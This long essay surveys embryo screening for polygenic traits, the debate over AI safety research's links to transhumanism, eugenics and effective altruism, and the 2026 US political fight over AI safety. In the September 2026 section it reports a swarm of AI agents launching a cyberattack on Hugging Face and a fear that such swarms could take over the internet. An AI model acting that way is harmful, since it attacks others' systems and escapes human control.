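In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called PGT-P unproven and said that clinics should not offer it outside supervised research. The committee also rejected selection for traits such as intelligence, but because it falls outside reproductive medicine. It declined to discuss such selection further, so doctors will not find an argument there against the most controversial use.

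European geneticists had called clinical use of the scores "unproven and unethical" in 2021, and ESHRE, the European society for fertility specialists, supported their position. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) pointed out that no standards existed for testing embryos this way.

These societies can advise their members but cannot stop a company from selling tests. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found no adequate evidence that the company could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Live Science (2026) reports that such misleading advertising has few consequences in practice.

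Some geneticists argue that a score can be useful even if nobody knows how its variants work, provided it separates people who will develop a condition from those who will not. Others reply that the scores depend too heavily on ancestry and circumstances. Porneso's example is a score for schooling based on sixteenth-century women, which would predict nothing about women today. He writes that most academics dismissed embryo selection until they learned that colleagues, some of them friends, were behind some of the companies. This split the field and gave the companies some legitimacy.

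Straub and colleagues want the field to set clear norms before companies offer scores for income or social status. In the published version of their comment, *Early-career-researcher-led best practices for social science and behavioural genetics*, they call the research community's response to the embryo market "muted". Panofsky found a similar reluctance to criticise colleagues after Jensen's article, though some of the colleagues now also have a financial interest.

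### What people say and what they choose

Public opinion on embryo selection depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. In a 2024 survey by Harvard Medical School, three in four American adults supported screening embryos for health conditions, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease.

Edmond Awad, Julian Savulescu and colleagues tested this distinction in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The University of Oxford's press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, gives the main results. The researchers recruited 1,467 American adults, using quotas to match the national population. They asked 735 whether they would test embryos for four attributes. The other 732 saw information about pairs of embryos and chose between them.

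| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of choosing an embryo at raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 |

On average, 67 per cent would test for the two medical conditions and 61 per cent for the two non-medical traits. The press release's headline is misleading, since most people said they would test for both traits. When people had to choose an embryo, they avoided low IQ and antisocial behaviour more strongly than poor vision. A parallel study of 623 adults in China had similar results.

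The 61 per cent figure is much higher than Harvard's third, perhaps because Awad's team asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier surveys asked about selecting for high IQ. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented every prediction in the same clear format, which made the behavioural scores look more reliable than they are. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so the study cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Savulescu has argued for years that parents have a moral reason to select the child likely to have the best life, but the journal approved the hypotheses and analysis plan before the team collected data, which limits how much his views could have affected the results.

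### Merchant, Harden and the step from fact to policy

Merchant thinks the danger of embryo screening lies in the beliefs it encourages. She expects screening for intelligence to strengthen the belief that poverty and racial inequality are mostly genetic. Parents might then spend money on their own children's DNA and lose interest in improving schools for everyone. She calls the pronatalism of the technology elite "a vehicle for eugenic activity". She also argues that sociogenomics, the study of DNA and social outcomes such as education and income, has its intellectual foundation in behavioural genetics, many of whose early researchers belonged to the American Eugenics Society and hoped their work would help raise the nation's intelligence.

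Dobzhansky's post in the society supports her historical account, and Jensen's testimony to Congress is a precedent for her worry about public spending. But her case against the scores rests on other evidence, such as their weaker predictions among siblings, and her forecast about parents would need separate evidence.

Kathryn Paige Harden, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, draws nearly the opposite political conclusion in *The Genetic Lottery* (2021). She argues that people don't earn their genes any more than they earn rich parents. If genes affect how far people get in school, success is partly luck, and a fair society should not leave the unlucky in poverty. She also wants researchers to use polygenic scores to find out which schools and policies help. In one study of American high schools, she and her colleagues found that students with low polygenic scores were less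 likely to drop mathematics if their schools served better-off families.

An egalitarian could reply that Harden's moral argument hardly needs genetics. People who think nobody deserves to be poor because of bad luck already have plenty of examples of such luck, such as the family a child is born into. Her practical argument is stronger, because a polygenic score can help show whether a school is doing well or has pupils who would have done well anywhere. But the score also picks up family advantages, so researchers have to use it with care.

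Many geneticists would reply to both Merchant and Harden that describing a difference does not commit anyone to a policy, since a government could give a child whose score predicts trouble with reading either more teaching or less. This is a good answer to the claim that twin studies or polygenic scores are inherently eugenic, but it does not remove all responsibility from researchers. Embryo companies build their scores from published genetic studies, so the geneticists who did that research helped make embryo selection possible whether or not they approved of it. Those who now work for the companies have gone well beyond description.

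### Scientists, funders and the public

The field's standing among other scientists is probably higher than at any time since 1969. Straub and colleagues found that the number of articles on genome-wide studies and polygenic scores in *Nature Human Behaviour* grew between 2017 and 2024, apart from a dip during the pandemic. Most of the remaining scientific criticism is about what the scores mean, and much of it comes from researchers in the field.

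Institutional support continues, although politics affects what researchers may do with it. The European Union funds doctoral research such as Porneso's. In the United States, the NIH has relaxed its wording on race, though no new finding prompted the change. Straub and colleagues also worry about cuts to national funding for genomic programmes meant to increase diversity. These programmes could make the scores more useful to people without European ancestry.

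Public trust is the hardest to judge, because surveys ask people whether they would test an embryo, not whether they trust the geneticists. The field depends on volunteers who give their DNA. The scientists who ran the two studies of American children decided not to tell the families that others had used their data for research on race and intelligence. When McIntire told some of the families, they said they should have heard it from the organisers, and several said they would never have taken part if they had known.

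## AI safety research and the charge of eugenic and effective altruist origins

Critics who tie AI safety research to eugenics usually start with its founders. Several of them met in the 1990s on mailing lists for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, illness and ordinary intelligence. Effective altruists then supplied much of the field's early money. Both links are real. The dispute is about how much of the field still has them and whether they count against its work.

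### From mailing lists to research institutes

The best-known mailing list belonged to the Extropians, the first organised transhumanist group. Its members discussed living forever, freezing the dead for later revival and settling space. Two of them, the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, became the most influential early authors on the dangers of AI.

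In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to hasten the singularity, the supposed point at which machines start improving themselves too fast for people to keep up. Within a few years he decided that a superhuman AI might destroy humanity, and the institute began to work on preventing that. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The investor Peter Thiel, an early donor, gave it more than $1 million.

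Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. He studied existential risks, meaning disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, the philosopher Émile Torres points out that Bostrom's first paper on these risks defined them in transhumanist terms. Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

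Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a much wider audience, discusses embryo selection. He estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points. Nucleus now predicts 7.2, and his figure is higher because he assumed a much better genetic predictor. He expected machine intelligence to improve faster than selection would raise human intelligence.

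### Who pays for the research

Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2018 it pledged up to £13.3 million to Bostrom's institute, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start a policy centre at Georgetown University.

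Governments and companies have since begun funding AI safety research too. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million, more than seven times the pledge to Bostrom's institute, to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. AI companies now employ their own safety teams.

The research has spread in the same way. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences. They found 34 AI safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Over the whole period, 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. That many papers could not all have come from members of a few transhumanist mailing lists.

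Established scientists also came to AI safety by other routes. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Neither had a background in transhumanism, although the organisation that collected the signatures had received effective altruist funding.

The old connections still matter, however. In the hostile essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the AI companies, the government safety institutes and the foundations are staffed by former members of the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. Silva did not record who paid the papers' authors or what those authors believed, so the counts do not show how much of the work still depends on effective altruist donors.

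### Insiders who worried about the field's reputation

Some of the people who built the field expected it to struggle to be taken seriously. In spring 2012 Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were planning a Cambridge centre to study existential risk. Price recalls telling Rees that people regarded some of its subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their reputation.

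They decided that the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight". It would use the good name of Cambridge and its supporters to make neglected subjects more respectable, and then work out which of them deserved attention. When the centre won a large grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation in 2015, one of its five subprojects was about reputation in science. At a workshop in 2017, researchers on AI risk spoke as "mavericks", alongside researchers on nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion.

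A famous university can get people to consider a subject, but its name is not evidence that the subject's claims are true. The centre also depended on some of the same people as the rest of the field, including Tallinn. He was a major donor to AI safety, and critics now include him among the billionaires who finance the ideologies they object to.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, looked for warnings in the history of other fields in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016. Two of the fields had barely grown in decades. Cryonicists, who freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology wanted to build tiny machines that could assemble almost anything atom by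 atom. Their leader, Eric Drexler, was largely excluded when the American government set up its national nanotechnology programme.

Muehlhauser noticed that both groups had sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists closest to them. Those scientists retaliated, and in the case of cryonics their boundary-work was unusually aggressive. According to one cryonicist's account, specialists in freezing living tissue called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

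Muehlhauser was very unsure that any of this had slowed the two fields, since their central claims may have been too doubtful to attract support. He also found encouraging examples, including bioethics. He estimated that donors had spent only $10 million to $20 million on it between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, and thought they had probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. He found that workshops, fellowships and professorships often worked. AI safety researchers have since begun to publish regularly at the main conferences of the neighbouring science, which the cryonicists could not do.

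### Three scandals and their effect

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist, and a court later convicted him of fraud. His Future Fund had committed about $160 million by that September, with AI safety among its main causes. The fund closed, and the bankruptcy administrators began asking some recipients to return their grants.

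Two months later, after hearing that someone was searching the archive of the Extropians' list, Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the list in 1996, at the age of 23. He had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. Torres, who had come across the email the year before, describes in Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (2023) the shock of reading it. Bostrom called the email disgusting, but he left the question of genetic differences between groups to others. He also said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, though he approved of some genetic screening by parents. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned what he had written.

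The third scandal came in June 2024, when the Guardian reported on a conference at Lighthaven, a rationalist venue in Berkeley. The speakers included people with links to race science, and one attendee called himself a "liberal eugenicist". The Guardian also reported that FTX's administrators wanted back about $5 million that they said had helped buy the site. The conference was about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and not about AI safety. But the organisation that runs Lighthaven also runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place.

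Silva's paper counts are the best available measure of what happened to the research over these years.

| Year | AI safety papers accepted | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of papers grew eightfold in the two years after the first two scandals. This rules out a general collapse in the field's standing with other scientists, but it doesn't show that the scandals were harmless. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and the interest it created could easily have hidden a smaller loss of standing. The number of conference papers is also weak evidence of public trust, and American politicians have since used the link with effective altruism against the field.

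Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024, but the email was probably not the main cause. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020, more than two years before the email became public. The scandal may have left the institute with fewer defenders.

### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru turned these connections into a general theory. Gebru is known for her research on bias in AI and left Google in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Torres had belonged to the longtermist movement, whose members think that how our actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics. In 2023 the two began using the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread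 through space and eventually re-engineer the universe.

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Its target is the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that could do almost any intellectual task, and it treats AI safety groups as part of that attempt. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, sets out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

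1. Eugenicists developed transhumanism. After the first wave of eugenics, which began with Galton, a second wave from the 1990s hoped to use genetic engineering and other technology to improve people within one generation.
2. The other six ideologies are closely connected with transhumanism, and many people belong to several of them.
3. Their followers expect technology to bring either paradise or extinction, and think that AGI will decide which.
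4. The prejudices of the old eugenicists are still common among them, along with a preoccupation with IQ.
5. Rich followers have paid for much of the effort to build AGI, so these ideologies drive the race.
6. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. AGI is therefore unsafe by design, and companies use talk of "safety" to avoid answering for the harm they already do.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build testable systems for defined tasks. They accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and may not know about the connection.

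The sixth step does not depend on the other five. An engineer with no opinion about Galton could agree that nobody can fully test a general system, and some safety researchers do agree. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts that no finite set of tests could establish that such a system is safe.

### Shared people and shared ideas

The evidence that AI safety shares members with these movements is good for the field's founders, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky each fit most of the ideologies in the TESCREAL acronym. The evidence is much weaker for the thousands of people who now write safety papers. Some of the ideologies also add very little to the case. For example, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

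In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan objects that the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will cause deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share many assumptions, and it would be odd to treat them as one movement.

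Torres answers that both sides hope for the same technological paradise and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. This may be true of Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but their disagreement about the risk matters a great deal for policy. If a shared ideology drives the race to build AGI, it is hard to explain why some of its main believers are trying to stop that race.

Eugenics and transhumanism are also historically linked. Julian Huxley, one of the scientists who kept arguing for eugenics after the war, popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Whether modern transhumanists are eugenicists depends on how eugenics is defined, which historians of the period after 1945 also disagree about. Most modern transhumanists reject state control of reproduction and want parents to choose. Torres calls this "liberal eugenics" and argues that it would restrict freedom in practice.

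Some members of the rationalist community are still interested in choosing children's genes. The LessWrong post *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* condemns the cruelty of past eugenic policies and tries to construct an ideology that would support reproductive genetics while preventing that cruelty from returning. As evidence of prejudice, Torres cites leading longtermists who have quoted Charles Murray with approval. Torres also mentions Peter Singer, whose philosophy inspired many effective altruists and who defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. These examples show that people in the movement have given such views consideration, but not how common the views are, because Torres looked for the worst cases.

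The worry about losing control of AI does not depend on any of these ideas. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. That was three decades before the Extropians. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users without holding a theory of human IQ or an opinion about embryo selection.

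### Does the origin bear on the truth?

Galton worked out regression to the mean because he wanted to breed better people, and the formula is still correct. A claim about AI that other people can check can likewise be correct regardless of why someone first made it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that researchers inside and outside the safety community have answered the TESCREAL argument this way, holding that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first raised the idea believed.

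Arguments from origin can also easily be used against the critics who make them, and few ideas on either side would survive if disreputable origins were enough to refute an idea. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own talk of secular religion to Christian theological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century.

Origins matter more when a claim rests on someone's judgement. Nobody can run an experiment to find the probability that AI will kill everyone, so the public has to decide how far to trust the people who estimate it. Duncan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than one in ten within a decade. The public can reasonably ask whether people who make such estimates reached them independently or learned them from the same friends and forums.

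The size of the estimate also determines how much the case for AI safety research depends on longtermism. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, which would justify a large research effort even if future generations counted for nothing. A one-in-a-billion chance means 8 expected deaths, and only the loss of enormous future populations could make that risk a top priority. Gebru remembers an acquaintance making this kind of argument from tiny probabilities more than ten years earlier. Brennan replies that no significant number of people have arranged their lives around such small odds, and that those who worry about AI mostly expect it soon.

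Brennan therefore thinks the disagreement with Torres is really about facts. Bristow and colleagues likewise identify the probability of uncontrollable AI as one of the root differences between the two camps. Values still have some influence, because people who agree on the odds may disagree about how much present harm to accept to reduce them. But critics should be reluctant to dismiss the danger because of the history of eugenics unless they can show that the danger is negligible, in which case they would not need that history.

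### A close-knit community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most useful academic study of how the field forms its judgements. They describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions.

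The activities reinforce one another. A typical student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take career advice from the same community and find a job at an AI company, then read safety papers on its forums. Donors who share the community's views can pay for several of these stages. Ahmed and colleagues found that FTX money helped bring the ideas into the mainstream in 2022, and that the community remained strong after the money was gone.

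A community like this can train people quickly and keep them working on a neglected problem. It can also make agreement among its members look more independent than it is, if they have all read the same few authors. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study rival groups in depth, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more insular than other young fields. AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, also tend to work with one another. Silva cites a co-authorship study that found AI safety and AI ethics largely separate.

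Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is independent checking. Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems act as people intend, and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing one could be as high as 28 per cent. One person coded all the papers, and the study did not compare them with ordinary machine learning papers, many of which also go unreplicated. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations properly. This is weak evidence, but it points to a fault that the field could correct without settling any argument about its origins.

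### Which harms the field studies

Critics can better reply that a field's founders influence which questions people ask, even if a finding may be sound whoever made it. *Whose Safety?* takes this position. Following the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, Silva argues that Western thought has treated the well-off white man as if he stood for all humanity. On this view, AI safety researchers count a harm as a catastrophe only if it would reach people like him.

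Silva found that 11 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 1 per cent of the safety papers studied human participants. Even fewer examined systems in use, which is how researchers have usually documented harm to Black people.

Silva acknowledges that this result follows partly from the definitions, because the models were told to classify work on social bias as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a danger from highly capable systems. As a separate check, the models recorded the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm in terms of safety. This check is better, but fairness researchers had their own vocabulary before "AI safety" became popular and had little reason to change it. Silva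 also used only titles and abstracts.

Whether such a division of labour is a fault depends on what the field claims to do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simple definition that AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A study of a biased hiring program would qualify. They argue that this definition is in tension with how people in the field talk about AI safety. Researchers who study only catastrophes can defend that choice, but they should not present their work as covering everything that makes AI safe.

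Silva's figures give limited support to the claim that safety research has crowded out the study of present harms. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, but at the general conferences the share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. The figures do not cover money or political attention, where critics think the loss has been greater.

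The link to eugenics is the least tested part of the paper. Silva takes it from Gebru and Torres and treats the lack of work on race as a result. Other causes could produce the same gap, since studies with human participants take longer and cost more than benchmarks. If belief in an AI apocalypse set the agenda, many papers should also address that risk, but only 28 of the 2,182 dealt with biological weapons, dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems or methods for controlling them. The count may miss some of that work, because the community publishes much of its research outside conferences. A more direct test would be whether safety researchers with transhumanist or effective altruist ties choose different problems from those without such ties.

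The gap can do harm, whatever its cause. Several papers Silva classified as ethics found that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes models behave acceptably, work badly for speakers of African American English. Safety researchers design many of these methods, but studies of whom they harm appear mostly outside the safety literature.

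## AI safety as a partisan label in American politics

Gebru, Torres and Silva criticise AI safety research from the left. In Washington, the loudest attacks have come from President Trump's administration and its allies in the technology industry, who associate the field with effective altruism and the left. These attacks peaked in September 2026. The public was also hearing a lot about the dangers of AI in those weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the attacks damaged researchers' standing.

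### How two governments dropped the word "safety"

In late 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. That February, Vice President J. D. Vance dismissed worries about safety in a speech at an AI summit in Paris. Three days later the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

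The British institute kept working on AI safety after its name changed. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, but in July 2025 it also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a central subject of AI safety. The American centre's work changed more. It became the government's main contact for companies that want voluntary tests, and Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, compare American systems with foreign ones and resist burdensome rules abroad. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

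Both governments therefore kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but distanced themselves from work on speech and bias, most of which AI ethics researchers had done. The word "safety" seems to have lost favour partly because of disputes over what technology companies let people say, in which safety researchers had played little part.

Fortune (2025) reported in July that the administration's AI plan had sidelined ethics and safety in favour of accelerationism, the view that companies should develop and release AI as fast as possible. The administration did not follow this view consistently. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes White House plans in May 2026 to put the most advanced models through safety evaluations. Critics feared that the president would use a licensing system for censorship, a complaint similar to the one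 Lutnick had made about his political opponents.

### Political groups with industry money

AI companies and their investors had meanwhile begun to spend heavily on elections. A political action committee called Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress who had written a bill requiring new AI safety standards. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* argues that the attack helped Bores, who had been far from the front of a crowded race until a $100 million effort singled him out. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, supported a second group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Anthropic announced its own committee, which takes donations from employees and supports candidates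 of both parties.

Some Republicans wanted strict rules on AI. In 2025 the president's allies in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, who objected that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. These Republicans worried more about children, jobs and religion than about extinction, but they had reason to support some of the same laws as safety researchers.

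### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a public note, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Duncan reports that Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, and that the note had over a hundred million views within a day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

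More than two dozen members of Congress, including some who rarely agree, called for action. Bernie Sanders, on the left, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz both responded to the warning. According to Fortune (2026), senators had previously treated extinction as a subject that could damage a career. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue and he had no public anger to draw on.

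On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, who had at first called the uproar over Coxon a psy-op, also backed more oversight.

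Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts, quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, points out that Trump put AI risk in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic, so even voters who knew nothing about AI could now choose a side based on party.

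Around the same time, a Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Some of this anger was probably about Anthropic, which the department was already quarrelling with and had tried to label a security risk. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

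### Johnston's count of the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR (an organisation that tests what AI models can do), and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation.

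These attacks had long circulated, and Johnston found that each rose sharply right after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's essay probably explains the interest in METR. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House or to people and groups linked to the AI industry. They included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. But several prolific critics, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who considers fear of AI industry hype.

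The timing is weaker evidence of a campaign than it looks, because a post with 173 million views will increase every kind of talk about AI. If the number of posts about AI rose tenfold that week, attacks on safety researchers would rise tenfold too, without anyone organising them. To rule this out, Johnston would have had to measure the attacks as a share of all posts about AI.

Johnston also searched for people who were making the attacks and then looked at who they were. This method can show that industry-linked accounts took part, but not what share of all the criticism came from them. The taxonomy mixes insults with ordinary policy arguments. People can favour liability law over regulation without wishing to discredit anyone, and investors such as Marc Andreessen had opposed slowing AI down for years before Coxon resigned.

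Johnston also takes a side. The Future of Life Institute, itself an advocacy group for AI safety, introduces Johnston on its podcast as the head of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies and has received a subpoena from OpenAI. Johnston fairly admits that many well-funded groups promote the opposite message and deserve scepticism too. The article's best-supported finding is the modest one that people with money or office at stake spread much of the criticism. Their stake is a reason to check what they claim, and the same applies to safety groups.

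### The attackers' case

Sacks calls his opponents a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that he says includes former Biden administration officials and wants rules that would handicap American companies. The funding does exist. Open Philanthropy, the large safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, even gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Effective altruists were also prominent among Anthropic's early staff and funders, though neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as one. A foundation that pays for research, trains the researchers and supports groups that lobby on the results has considerable influence, which voters may reasonably want to know about.

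Sacks and his co-hosts went further and suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated operation. They linked the timing to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download. They had no better evidence of coordination than Johnston had for the opposite charge.

The attackers are also right that effective altruism leans left. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of members placed themselves on the left. Members were also mostly male and white, with an average age of 32. Some favour open borders, a position their opponents have readily quoted. But the survey covered a movement that also works on malaria and farm animals, so it is weak evidence about the politics of the people who write AI safety papers.

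The attackers' most substantial argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, and Altman answered it by asking for international coordination. The objection does not depend on who funds the research, but it also does not show that the danger is a hoax, because a dangerous technology would be just as dangerous if both countries raced to build it.

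Critics of Trump attacked the same people that month for different reasons. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, considered the movement's excesses far worse than the doom-mongering that bothered the president. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compared safety researchers to drone experts who ignore collisions with passenger jets because they are worried that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly the drones. Greenwood also complained that money has gone to the distant danger while experienced specialists in present harms have lost their jobs. Duncan traces ties from the rationalist community to a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy and whose ideas reached the vice president's office. The administration, meanwhile, was presenting the same community as an arm of the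 left. Critics can find both kinds of member in such a loose community, so neither set of examples is much evidence about the field as a whole.

### Polls on the risk

Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll published on 16 September saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether the country should slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Forlini describes the 63 per cent as those who see at least a moderate risk, and suggests that opposition to AI grew after the administration's attacks began. But one poll cannot show growth, and this one came out two days after Trump's posts, too soon to measure their effect.

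Two other polls from the same period give results by party. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September about whether they put safety or innovation first and what they thought of the president's AI policy. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey from 18 to 21 September about how serious respondents thought the risks were.

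| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 50% | 18% |

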